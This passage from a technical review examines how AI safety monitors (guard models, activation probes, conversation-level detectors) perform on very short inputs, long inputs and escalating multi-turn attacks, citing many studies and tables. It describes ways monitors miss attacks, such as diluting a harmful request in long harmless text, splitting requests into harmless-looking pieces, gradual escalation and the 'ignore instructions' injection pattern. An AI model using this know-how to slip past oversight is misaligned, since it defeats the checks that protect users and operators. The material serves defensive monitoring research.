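Newer monitors are also poorly calibrated. Lek and colleagues measured average errors of 12.7% for Llama Guard 4 and 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard model. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as moderators, found that the error of Llama 3.1 8B was 3% on harmful items and 73% on the harmless items it was prone to flag. Guard models that reason before answering can be even harder to adjust. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of one such model's scores were at zero or one, leaving almost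 no room to choose a threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall.

### False alarms from trigger words

"Unsafe" is a trigger word, a word that a classifier has learned to associate with harm and reacts to even in harmless text. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) studied this problem in prompt injection detectors. Many injection attacks tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions, so a detector can learn to treat "ignore" as a sign of an attack. It may then flag a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning.

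Li and Liu built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences, to measure the problem. They looked for words that rank much higher by frequency in attacks than in ordinary prompts, then had a language model and three human evaluators filter the list. A language model wrote 113 sentences with one of these trigger words, 113 with two and 113 with three, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. The table shows the share of sentences that each system correctly passed as harmless.

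| System | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 2.7% | 0% | 0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 76.1% | 47.8% | 46.0% |
| LakeraGuard | 90.3% | 92.9% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 85.8% | 78.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 100% | 99.1% |
| InjecGuard | 91.2% | 89.4% | 81.4% |

Most systems did worse with three trigger words than with one. Subject matter may explain part of this, because the three-word set has more technical questions and fewer everyday ones. Li and Liu describe 50% as random guessing, which is misleading because NotInject contains no attacks, so a system that flags nothing scores 100%. Llama Guard 3 came close to 100% but caught only 28% of the attacks in their other tests. PromptGuard caught 97% of attacks but flagged nearly every harmless sentence in NotInject.

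Li and Liu trained their own detector, InjecGuard, using a much broader single-token test than the one on guard models. After a first round of training, they fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No token is an attack by itself, so each flagged token revealed a bias. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, added these to the training data, and retrained the detector from scratch. Its accuracy on NotInject rose from 64% to 87%, and it caught slightly more attacks. With 2,000 sentences, accuracy on NotInject reached 93%, but the share of attacks caught fell from 77% to 71%.

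The gain may be smaller on real traffic. Li and Liu used the same model and instructions to write the extra training sentences and the NotInject sentences, so the detector trained on text much like its test. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained detectors on additional harmless examples that resembled attacks. False alarms almost vanished on their curated test sentences but remained common on security-related prompts from public collections. One detector with an F1 score (a combined measure of recall and the share of flags that are correct) above 0.98 on ordinary test data flagged about a third of those public prompts. Changing the threshold didn't let any of the three detectors reach an F1 of 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, so the rates are not estimates for everyday use.

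Newer general-purpose models do well on NotInject. *CourtGuard* (2025) reports scores above 90% for detectors built by prompting Llama and Phi models. In Lek and colleagues' tests, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged none of the sentences with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three, while Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 1.8% and 10.6%. Most of the models in that comparison look for harmful content in general, so words typical of injection attacks may not trigger them, but other words do. WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Lenin and colleagues list similar mistakes on replies that mention coke the drink or shooting photographs.

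### Newer guard models and very short text

No published study appears to have tested a guard model released in 2025 or 2026 on single words or blank prompts. The results for the space and the word "unsafe" therefore describe models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may do better or worse. Studies of input length don't report separate results for single words either. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guard models on inputs from about 250 to 32,000 tokens. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) groups all inputs under 256 tokens together, so a single word would fall in the same group as a long paragraph.

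Lek and colleagues provide the closest recent evidence. They revealed prompts to guard models from left to right, a tenth at a time. The prompts came from XSTest and were mostly one sentence long, so the early steps contained only a few words. Scores often jumped from low to nearly certain when an alarming phrase appeared. In one example, moving "credit card details" elsewhere in the sentence could reverse the verdict. The scores depended on short fragments rather than the whole request.

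Lek and colleagues' own model, LLaDA-Guard, changed its score more gradually. It hides parts of the text and compares how well it can reconstruct them under two assumptions, that the text is safe and that it is unsafe. It then estimates the likelihood ratio from all the words. This should suit short inputs, since an ordinary word is about equally easy to reconstruct under either assumption, but Lek and colleagues didn't test it on single words.

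## How do activation probes behave when there are few tokens to read?

Most activation probes score tokens one at a time, then combine the scores into a single number. In a long prompt, the combining rule determines whether one harmful sentence among thousands of harmless ones still affects the final score. In a one-word message, the same rule may halve the score, leave it noisy, or have nothing to combine. A threshold that works on long prompts can therefore fail on short ones.

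### Averages

Kramár and colleagues compare the main rules in their study of probes for Gemini. The simplest probe multiplies each number in a token's activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If s₁ is the first token's score, s₂ the second's and so on, a mean probe gives a message of n tokens the score

mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n

The monitor adds a constant that it learned in training and flags the message if the result is above a threshold.

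An average over few tokens is noisy. Suppose the tokens of harmless messages score −1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the monitor flags any message with a mean above 0. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of the mean over n tokens is 1/√n. The monitor then flags 16% of harmless one-token messages, 2.3% of four-token messages and 0.13% of nine-token messages. To keep the false-positive rate at 1%, the threshold would have to be 1.33 for one token, 0.16 for four and −0.77 for a hundred. Neighbouring tokens tend to have related scores, so real averages become reliable more slowly as messages get longer than this calculation suggests.

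Long inputs have the opposite problem. A harmful request of 20 tokens that each score 4 has a mean score of 4, but surrounding it with 980 harmless tokens that each score −1 lowers the mean to −0.9.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, introduced a moving-average probe to deal with this dilution. It updates a running score at each token and reports the highest value reached:

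new running score = 0.5 × token's score + 0.5 × old running score

The running score starts at zero, so after the first token it is only half that token's score. If every token scores 2.0, the running score is 1.0, then 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. It passes a threshold of 1.6 only at the third token, so a two-token message with the same token scores raises no alarm.

This example uses raw scores, as Kramár and colleagues do. Cunningham and colleagues first convert each token's score to a number between 0 and 1, so the slow start caps the score a short message can reach. A one-token message can score at most 0.5, and a three-token message at most 0.875. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor could never flag a message of three tokens or fewer.

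Heavier smoothing lengthens the delay. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives each new token a weight of 0.1 in the running score. If the running score starts at zero and every token scores 2.0, it passes 1.6 at the 16th token.

Dividing the running score by 1 − 0.5ᵏ after k tokens removes this delay and restores the full 2.0 at the first token. Alfano and colleagues avoid the problem in the sliding averages they tested by dividing by the number of tokens available so far. However, the first score is then as noisy as any other single token's, so the operator misses fewer attacks but gets more false alarms.

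### Attention, maximums and windows

An attention probe learns which tokens matter. It passes each activation through a small neural network, and each of several "heads" then gives token j a score vⱼ and an importance aⱼ. The head's output is a weighted average:

head's output = Σ exp(aⱼ) × vⱼ ÷ Σ exp(aⱼ)

The sums run over all the tokens, and the probe adds up the outputs of its heads. With one token, the exponentials cancel and each head outputs v₁, so whatever the probe learned about the importance of tokens has no effect.

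Attention can still dilute a signal in a long text. If one revealing token has an importance 5 higher than every other token's, it receives 94% of the weight among 10 tokens but only 1.5% among 10,000.

Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe replaces the weighted average with a maximum. Each head outputs its highest token score, and the probe adds these up. On one token, this gives the same result as an attention probe with the same learned weights. On a long text, harmless tokens can't dilute the highest score, but each one is another chance for a false alarm. If a harmless token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing the threshold, and tokens are independent, then

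chance of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

Suppose a probe flags a message when any token scores above a threshold, and each harmless token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. The probe would then flag 0.05% of harmless 5-token messages and 63% of harmless 10,000-token messages, so one threshold can't suit both lengths. Keeping the false-positive rate at 1% requires a per-token chance of about 1 in 500 for 5-token messages and about 1 in a million for 10,000-token messages. The stricter threshold would miss more harmful short messages. For example, if harmless token scores follow a bell curve and a harmful 5-token message contains one revealing token that scores, on average, four standard deviations higher, the threshold for 5 tokens would catch about 87% of such messages, while the threshold for 10,000 would catch about 23%.

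Real token scores are not independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits that don't assume independence. If each of n opportunities has a false-alarm chance of p, the chance of at least one false alarm is between p and n × p, capped at 1. When p is 0.01%, the chance over 10,000 tokens could be anywhere from 0.01% to 100%, so operators need to measure false alarms separately at different lengths. They could then set a threshold for each length range, but every range needs its own harmless examples. Under Gao's formula, being 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most 1% takes at least 299 independent examples per range.

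The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests calculates an attention-weighted average for every window of ten consecutive tokens and reports the highest average. The formula doesn't cover windows that would begin before the first token. If the software uses only complete windows, a nine-token message gets no score. If it averages whatever tokens are available, the first window contains a single token, and one noisy value can set the score of the whole message.

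### What a probe reads in a one-word message

Few messages reach a model as a single token. Chat software wraps each message in a template, which adds tokens that mark who is speaking and where the turn ends. Many services also add a system prompt with the operator's instructions. With these additions, a one-word message can easily become ten tokens or more.

These extra tokens affect the combining rules. These models process text from left to right, so the activations of tokens before the message are the same whatever the user wrote. Those tokens can get a moving average past its slow start, but they provide no evidence about the message. Tokens after the message can carry information about it.

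Some probes read only one position, after the message. The probe in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reads the activation at the end of the template, just before the model begins its reply. It reads one activation whether the message is one word or a thousand, so it needs no rule for combining activations from different tokens.

A monitor can also add its own text to the input. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, placed a 29-token instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify it. They read the probe at the end of the instruction, then discarded the instruction so that it couldn't influence the reply. Across nine sets of attacks that the probe had not seen in training, average AUROC rose by 3.8 points for a Llama model, 3.2 for a Gemma model and 0.6 for a Qwen model. Asking for the label A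 or B, with no mention of harm, worked about as well. Unrelated text made almost no difference on Llama, but on Gemma it gave a smaller gain than the instruction did.

David and Fomin did not test the method on single words. It may help with them, because it gives the model more computation and the probe a consistent place to read, but it can't supply evidence that the word doesn't contain.

Later in a conversation, the probe has more to work with, because the activations for "yes, go on" also reflect the earlier messages.

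*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) shows how much information a monitor can have even when the reply is one token long. The researchers asked models questions with two possible answers, such as whether someone in a story from an online forum was in the wrong, and tried to influence the answer with a hint. The models answered in one token, with no written reasoning. The researchers then tested whether monitors could detect that the hint had changed the answer. The gap between the model's scores for the two options, a single number from its calculation of the answer, had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 across four models. Monitors with access to the model's stored state for the whole exchange reached 0.96 to 0.98.

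This is only indirect evidence about misuse probes, because the monitors predicted the model's behaviour rather than the user's intent. The best monitors were also trained additions to the model that could use the full context, while a small probe that reads only "yes" has much less information.

Information about earlier text can also become harder for a probe to detect as a conversation continues. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) trained probes to recognise whether a film review was positive. On Llama 3.1 8B, a simple probe's accuracy fell from 87.4% at the end of the prompt to 83.5% after the model had written 5 tokens and 75.4% after 20, even though the review was still available to the model. By the same reasoning, a probe reading a short reply may detect information from the previous message more easily than information from a message twenty turns ago.

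### The unusual first token

The first token of an input poses a further problem. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that, in nearly all the models tested, the first position produces extremely large activations in the middle layers, whatever the token. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each token's activation normally draws on the tokens before it. The first token can draw only on itself, so that step reduces to the same calculation for every prompt.

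A probe's score depends more on the activation's direction than on its size. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that, after a certain layer, the first token's activation points in almost the same direction for every input. A probe on one of these later layers would probably give "bread" and "bomb" nearly the same score if either were the first token.

In standard GPT-2 models, the first token's activation is nearly ten times as large as those of other tokens, according to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in more recent designs, large activations appeared mainly at "Summer" and the first full stop in the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes a related effect, in which later tokens give the first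 one a large share of their attention even if it isn't a special start marker.

*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) studied features, which are patterns in the activations that researchers try to match to concepts. Some features seemed to respond to the pronoun "I" at the start of a sentence. When the researchers put "1." in front of the sentence, those features responded to the number instead, because they had been responding to the first position rather than the pronoun.

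This can make a mean probe's score depend on length. Suppose the first token always scores 10 and the other tokens average −1. A five-token message has a mean of 1.2, while a thousand-token message has a mean of about −0.99. Alfano and colleagues' probe standardises the size of each activation before scoring it, which reduces the effect of size but not of the shared direction.

The problem may not extend far beyond the first token. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested whether features respond to new text about their concept. About 30% of the test texts had five or fewer tokens before the relevant word, and most of these still activated the feature.

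Chat templates also reduce this risk, because a marker or system prompt normally takes the first position instead of the user's words. The risk is greater if a service sends raw text without a template, or if a probe includes the start marker in its average. Excluding that marker is a simple precaution.

### Probes trained on one length and used on another

The largest published test of length mismatch is Kramár and colleagues' study of cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of their probes on 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 harmless short prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. They made long test prompts by surrounding short requests with code from public repositories, and the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points, then used validation data without long prompts to choose the best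 version and its threshold.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (linear) | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Moving average (linear) | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
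| Rolling window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The results on long prompts match the arithmetic. The two probes that average over the whole prompt missed nearly all the long attacks, while the probes that take a maximum caught these attacks but flagged many more harmless long prompts. At the threshold Kramár and colleagues used, the attention probe flagged no harmless long prompts and missed most of the long attacks, although they describe its weakness on long inputs as flagging too much.

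On short prompts, the combining rule made much less difference. The probes missed 8.6% to 15.3% of attacks, and the prompted language model did no better than the best of them. However, these "short" prompts can be thousands of tokens long. The study doesn't show how often the probes miss a five-token attack, where the moving average's slow start and the incomplete windows would matter.

The linear probes in this comparison may have performed worse because their training settings were designed for larger probes. On twelve public datasets, a linear probe trained in the same way had a median AUROC of about 0.81, compared with about 0.94 for a standard method in earlier work. The number of long attacks is also unclear. The paper lists 1,718 in one place, but elsewhere reports that only 436 remained after removing overlaps with the training data. Neither problem is likely to explain a jump from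 13.7% to 99.1% in the same probe.

Training on both long and short prompts largely solved the problem for the attention probe, which then missed 1.3% of long attacks and 9.4% of short ones. The long examples therefore did not harm its recall on short prompts. It flagged 0.6% of harmless short prompts, up from 0.3%. But training cost 22 times as much, so Kramár and colleagues looked for a better combining rule instead.

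Length also affects probes that read only one position. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* tested a monitor that compares the last token's activation with those of 50 allowed and 50 rejected example prompts. It classifies a new prompt by a vote among the 13 most similar examples, with closer matches counting for more. The monitor also puts an instruction before every prompt, so even a one-word prompt would come with other text.

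The original examples were all at most 256 tokens long. On a test of harmful content, the monitor's AUROC was as follows:

| Length of prompt | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 256 tokens | 0.777 | 0.706 |
| 257 to 1,000 tokens | 0.736 | 0.628 |
| More than 1,000 tokens | 0.587 | 0.521 |

The cause was partly a shift in the activations. In a second test, on answers that a source document didn't support, the researcher compared the average activation of acceptable answers with that of the short examples. On Qwen3.5-4B, the cosine similarity (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated) was 0.84 for short inputs and 0.26 for long ones. A monitor that scores inputs by their closeness to short examples will therefore give every long prompt a low score, harmful or not.

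Using longer examples for longer prompts raised the average AUROC on long harmful content from 0.554 to 0.722. Reading the activations at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it further to 0.828, above the average of 0.742 on short prompts. The short and long prompts had different content, so length may not explain the difference, but longer prompts give a monitor more evidence if it can use it.

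Mixing short and long examples in one set made short prompts harder to judge. When the researcher combined the activation score with a text-based score, AUROC on short prompts fell from 0.810 to 0.791 for Qwen and from 0.746 to 0.700 for Gemma. Using a separate set for each length avoided this drop.

Examples that are too long may also cause errors on very short inputs. In the second test, which used inputs of 257 to 1,000 tokens, examples longer than 512 tokens gave an average AUROC of 0.649, compared with 0.710 for the short examples and 0.853 for a mixture. The long and short examples came from different collections, so subject matter may have contributed to the difference. But the result suggests that an operator shouldn't judge one-word messages by comparing them with paragraphs.

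### Length as a shortcut

A probe can also learn to use length as evidence. In one of the public datasets in Kramár and colleagues' study, the task is to tell whether a description is short, and every type of probe they tried had a median AUROC that rounded to 1.00. If attacks in the training data are longer than harmless texts, the probe can use that difference instead of learning to recognise harm.

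Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found this problem in probes for prompt injection. An injection makes the tool result longer and, in their test data, tends to appear at predictable points in the conversation. A classifier given only four numbers about position and three about length, with no text or activations, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. Ordinary probes scored 0.97 to 1.00 on the same test.

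Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with the same moment in a conversation without the injection. In applications they had been trained on, ordinary probes flagged a median of 80% of these harmless cases across six models. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices in the same format as an attack. After the researchers added such cases to the training data and used a slightly different classifier, the rates fell to 17% and 11%.

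They measured false alarms rather than missed fragments, but the same shortcut could cause both. If a probe has learned that injected tool results are long, a three-word injection lacks one of the signs the probe relies on. The improved probe had a related weakness in applications it had not trained on. At the default threshold, it flagged only 58% of attacks without special formatting, compared with 95% for the ordinary probe. It ranked those attacks above harmless cases more reliably than the ordinary probe did. Much of the loss therefore came from a threshold that was too high for its lower scores.

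Probes can also rely on trigger words, as guard models do. In the segment-level study, most probes wrongly flagged harmless discussions of strategy in a game. This reliance matters more in short texts. If a probe averages its scores across tokens, the surrounding tokens in a long discussion can offset one trigger word, but in a three-token message that word's score counts for a third of the average.

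### A probe on isolated requests

Alfano and colleagues tested their Iris Cyber Probe on 1,000 harmful requests about known attack techniques and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests from CyberSecEval, a public set of tests. Each request appeared without any surrounding conversation. The harmless requests came from a test of whether models refuse too readily, so many of them were probably hard negatives. The researchers kept the thresholds they had chosen on long agent sessions.

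| Monitor | Harmful requests caught, looser threshold | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests caught, stricter threshold | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 78.7% | 5.7% | 67.6% | 2.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 76.7% | 3.3% | 62.2% | 0.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 75.5% | 2.9% | 57.6% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 2.3% | 52.7% | 0.1% |

The probe caught more harmful requests than any other monitor at both settings, but it also flagged more harmless ones. GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek all ranked the requests better than the probe at false-positive rates below 10%. At the stricter threshold, an alarm from the probe multiplies the odds of misuse by about 34 (its likelihood ratio), while one from GLM-5.3 Flash multiplies them by more than 200. The GLM figure is very uncertain because it is based on only two false alarms.

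The probe's recall was lower than on its main test, where it caught 94.7% of harmful requests within agent sessions at the looser threshold. Its memory of earlier tokens, which helped in those sessions, did not clearly help here. Two other versions, one that scored each token separately and one that used attention, had rescaled AUROCs within 0.01 of the full probe's at false-positive rates below 10%. These differences were no larger than the standard errors.

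Short context alone may not explain the drop. In Alfano and colleagues' synthetic agent sessions, both the probe and the language models generally did better when there was less text before the passage they were judging. The isolated requests also differed from the training data in subject, style and source. Because these requests fully stated what the user wanted, the test is weak evidence of how a monitor would perform on a fragment such as "yes, go on".

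### Accuracy from one token upward

Nobody seems to have published a test of how a misuse probe's accuracy changes as the input grows from a single token. The closest studies vary how much the model has written rather than how much the user has sent.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model's answer would be false, taking readings just before the answer began and at each of the next four positions. For Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC was 0.630 before the answer and 0.601 at the last position. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model's reasoning would fail to reach a conclusion. AUROC stayed between 0.56 and 0.62 across nine checkpoints, and one of the best results came after only 50 tokens. In both studies, the complete question was available to the probe at every reading, so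 the earlier readings had as much of the user's text as the later ones.

Shortened harmful prompts alone would not make a useful test for misuse, because the first two words of a harmful request are often the same as those of a harmless one, and a probe that doesn't flag them has made no mistake. Giving a text classifier the same tokens would help show whether a miss comes from missing evidence or from a weakness in the probe. Researchers would also have to keep the template fixed and report false positives at each length, because an average over all lengths could hide a rule that never flags two-token messages.

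## What do monitors miss when harm builds up over a conversation?

A harmful purpose can emerge gradually. Someone might begin with general questions about network security, move on to a particular kind of system, and finish by asking how to break into one. Each request goes only slightly further than the one before, and the last ones can be as short as "do the second one" because they refer to what the model has written.

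*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes attacks in which no single turn looks unsafe and the harmful content appears only after the user and the model have built enough shared context. It cites a public collection of 537 multi-turn attacks written by people, which exploit the coherence of a conversation in ways that automated single-message attacks don't. It concludes that a detector has to reason over the dialogue history. However, the history only helps if the monitor can pick out the relevant parts.

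### Misses and false alarms on escalating conversations

In Kramár and colleagues' study of Gemini, the monitors could read the whole conversation, but most still missed far more escalating attacks than short ones.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn security talk flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (linear) | 13.7% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
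| Rolling window (the selected probe) | 8.6% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Moving average (linear) | 11.4% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 20.9% | 13.1% |

The selected probe and Flash missed the same share of short attacks, but the probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks. The mean probe did worst, probably because the harmless opening turns pulled down its average. The moving average probe caught nearly every attack, but it also flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations. It was only about 1.25 times as likely to flag an attack as one of these harmless conversations, so it was mostly detecting talk about security.

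Flash missed fewer attacks than the selected probe but raised more false alarms. The false-positive rates are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test set had 61 harmless conversations. If so, Flash flagged 12 of them and the probe flagged 7, a difference that chance could easily produce. The miss rates are consistent with a set of 259 attacks, of which the probe missed 68 and Flash missed 35, and that difference is much harder to attribute to chance.

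Real escalation may be harder to detect than these results suggest. The conversations are synthetic, and the attacks become explicitly malicious by the end, so a monitor could catch many of them by reading the last few messages carefully. But Kramár and colleagues chose the probes' thresholds using data without any multi-turn conversations, and including some might close part of the gap.

### More context or more attempts?

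Attackers succeed more often over a conversation than with a single message. The usual explanation is that the accumulated context weakens the model's defences, but a conversation also gives the attacker more tries.

*AutoAdv* (2025), an automated attack system, succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% of the time with one. The paper attributes the improvement to gradual steering and to defences that erode during the conversation. Simple repetition could produce nearly the same result, since five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time (1 − 0.65⁵). Attempts at the same request aren't really independent, because the model will nearly always refuse some requests. Repetition alone would therefore probably achieve less than 88%, but the comparison doesn't show how much less.

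Other results suggest that attacks often don't need conversation history to succeed. *PsychJail* (2026) trained an attacker to persuade models over several turns. Against Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on the first turn for 67.2% of 543 prompts, and by the third turn for 79.7%. About 84% of those successes therefore needed no earlier conversation. However, the training favoured early success, so other attackers may depend more on history. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compared multi-turn attacks under equal resources and found that random resampling can rival more elaborate ways of varying an attack. This held when the attacker also had a strong model to write the messages and good control over how the conversation unfolded.

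The best evidence that context has an effect apart from the number of attempts comes from *SoK* (2026), which compares escalation with plain persistence. In the persistence condition, the attacker responds to each refusal by repeating the request with minor rewording. Conversations in the two conditions are similar in length, but only the escalating ones develop towards the harmful goal. Escalation worked better, so the extra attempts don't explain all of its success. *MultiBreak* (2026) counted success on one attempt and still found that conversations worked better than single messages with the same harmful aims. However, a different system wrote the single messages, so they may have been weaker.

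Conversation history can also help an attacker decide what to write next, even if it has no effect on the model. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) distinguishes this from a direct effect on the model by removing earlier messages from an attack while keeping the later ones unchanged. If a late message still works without the earlier ones, it must contain most of the request.

Repetition and accumulated context probably both contribute to the harm. Repeated attempts leave several nearly complete requests in the transcript, so even a monitor that reads one message at a time has several chances to catch one. If it had 60% recall and independent errors, it would miss all of five attempts only about 1% of the time. The true figure is higher because its errors on rewordings of the same request will be correlated. When the harm depends on earlier context, the later messages may be too ambiguous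 for a per-message monitor to flag, however many it reads.

### A memory that updates with each message

The sequential tests described earlier carry forward a single running total. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, built a detector that carries forward a memory of 2,048 numbers in each of three layers. When a user's message arrives, a small language model converts it into an embedding. A recurrent network, which is a network that feeds its previous state back into its next calculation, then updates the memory:

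new memory = (1 − z) × old memory + z × candidate memory

The network calculates the candidate from the new message and selected parts of the old memory. It also calculates a z value between 0 and 1 for each number in the memory. If z is 0.1, that number keeps 90% of its old value. A message such as "yes, go on" should ideally produce low z values, so the memory barely changes. The final classifier takes both the memory and the embedding of the new message as input, so it can catch an openly harmful message at once.

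Albrethsen and colleagues describe a network that encodes the user's messages but not the model's replies. "Yes, go on" could then be hard to interpret if the model had brought up the dangerous topic.

The network's training set had 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious and some of them synthetic. The test set had 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations.

| Detector | Recall | Share of flags that were correct | F1 | Average turn of detection |
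|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | 86% | 0.84 | 4.24 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | 76% | 0.67 | 5.83 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 57% | 83% | 0.67 | 5.03 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42% | 65% | 0.51 | 6.09 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 36% | 84% | 0.51 | 3.12 |

The detection times are hard to compare because each detector caught a different set of attacks. Qwen3Guard looks fastest, but Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that it mainly caught the obvious attacks. An average of 4.24 turns also doesn't show whether the alarm came before the model gave harmful help.

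It isn't clear how much of DeepContext's lead comes from its memory, because it wasn't compared with the same network without the memory. DeepContext also led on single messages, where memory is useless, with an F1 of 0.98 against 0.88 for the next best detector. That lead must come from the encoder or the training data, which probably helped on conversations too.

Conversation length may also have helped detection. The attacks had a median of 7 turns and the harmless conversations a median of 4, so a detector could gain accuracy just by flagging longer conversations more often. The researchers also work for Highflame, which sells AI security products, and have published only part of the training data.

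The recall and precision imply that DeepContext flagged about 3.5% of harmless conversations and was about 23 times as likely to flag a harmful one. When misuse is rare, most alarms at that ratio would be false.

A side result in Albrethsen and colleagues' paper supports some kind of selective memory. They gave four language models either the full conversation or only the last five turns. None did better with the full conversation, and Llama Guard 4's F1 score fell from 0.51 with the last five turns to 0.42 with all of them. A longer transcript can therefore make a monitor less accurate if it can't pick out the relevant turns.

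### Tracking specific signs of risk

None of the numbers in DeepContext's memory has a fixed meaning, so an operator can't easily find out why it raised an alarm. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, track three quantities that a person can inspect:

- **Drift** is the distance between the conversation's opening purpose and a summary of its current state. It equals 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings.
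- **Disclosure** measures how much sensitive detail the model has revealed about each person, organisation or place. It grows faster as a profile nears completion, because the formula squares the share of possible details revealed.
- **Refusal trend** is the slope of the model's refusals over the last six turns. A falling refusal rate raises the risk.

After each turn, the software recalculates drift, adds any new disclosures and refits the refusal trend. The simplest version rescales the three values and combines them with fixed weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. A learned version, CRA-Net, feeds them and five other numbers, including the length of the reply, into a small recurrent network that updates its memory much as DeepContext does.

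Mishra and colleagues found that in CoSafe, a public dataset, every gradually escalating conversation had three turns and every other conversation had one, so counting turns gave a perfect AUROC of 1. To remove this cue, they generated 1,200 synthetic conversations with exactly eight user turns each. Half were harmful, and each harmful conversation had a harmless counterpart on a similar topic.

They built these conversations from fixed templates, then had GPT-4o mini reword the templates to test whether the detectors were memorising phrases. The table gives the AUROC on test conversations before and after rewording. The variant in the third row discourages the network from learning features specific to one type of attack.

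| Detector | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 0.598 | 0.569 |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 |
| CRA-Net, discouraged from learning attack types | 0.919 | 0.919 |
| GPT-4o mini reading the full transcript | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Much of CRA-Net's original advantage depended on the exact phrases. The perfect scores in the last row show that a language model could solve this test by reading the conversation. On a later version with five types of attack, two small guard models, Llama Guard 3 1B and Qwen3Guard 0.6B, scored 0.996 and 0.992 without training on the benchmark. The test therefore doesn't show that a monitor needs explicit risk variables.

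CRA-Net may not be faster overall than Llama Guard 3, which needed 84 milliseconds for a whole transcript. CRA-Net takes 0.2 milliseconds to score an eight-turn conversation, but calculating the signals took 73 milliseconds per turn in the same test.

CRA-Net also performed poorly on unfamiliar attacks. When Mishra and colleagues trained it on four types of attack and tested it on the fifth, the average AUROC was 0.628. It was 1.000 for attacks that gradually wear down refusals, but 0.339, worse than guessing, for attacks that split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. Some of the failures come from the design of the signals. In one set of conversations, the harmless ones were about famous historical figures, while the harmful ones used invented names. The software detected the famous names more readily, so its disclosure measure often gave the harmless conversations higher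 scores.

A more encouraging test used 750 attacks, which the paper describes as human-written, and 222 harmless conversations, all with three user turns. CRA-Net ranked these unfamiliar conversations well, with an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.695 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.997 for Qwen3Guard. However, an operator who kept the threshold chosen on the synthetic data would have caught only 20.7% of the attacks, at a false-positive rate of 1.8%. The attacks and the harmless conversations also came from different datasets, so differences in style may have made them easier to separate.

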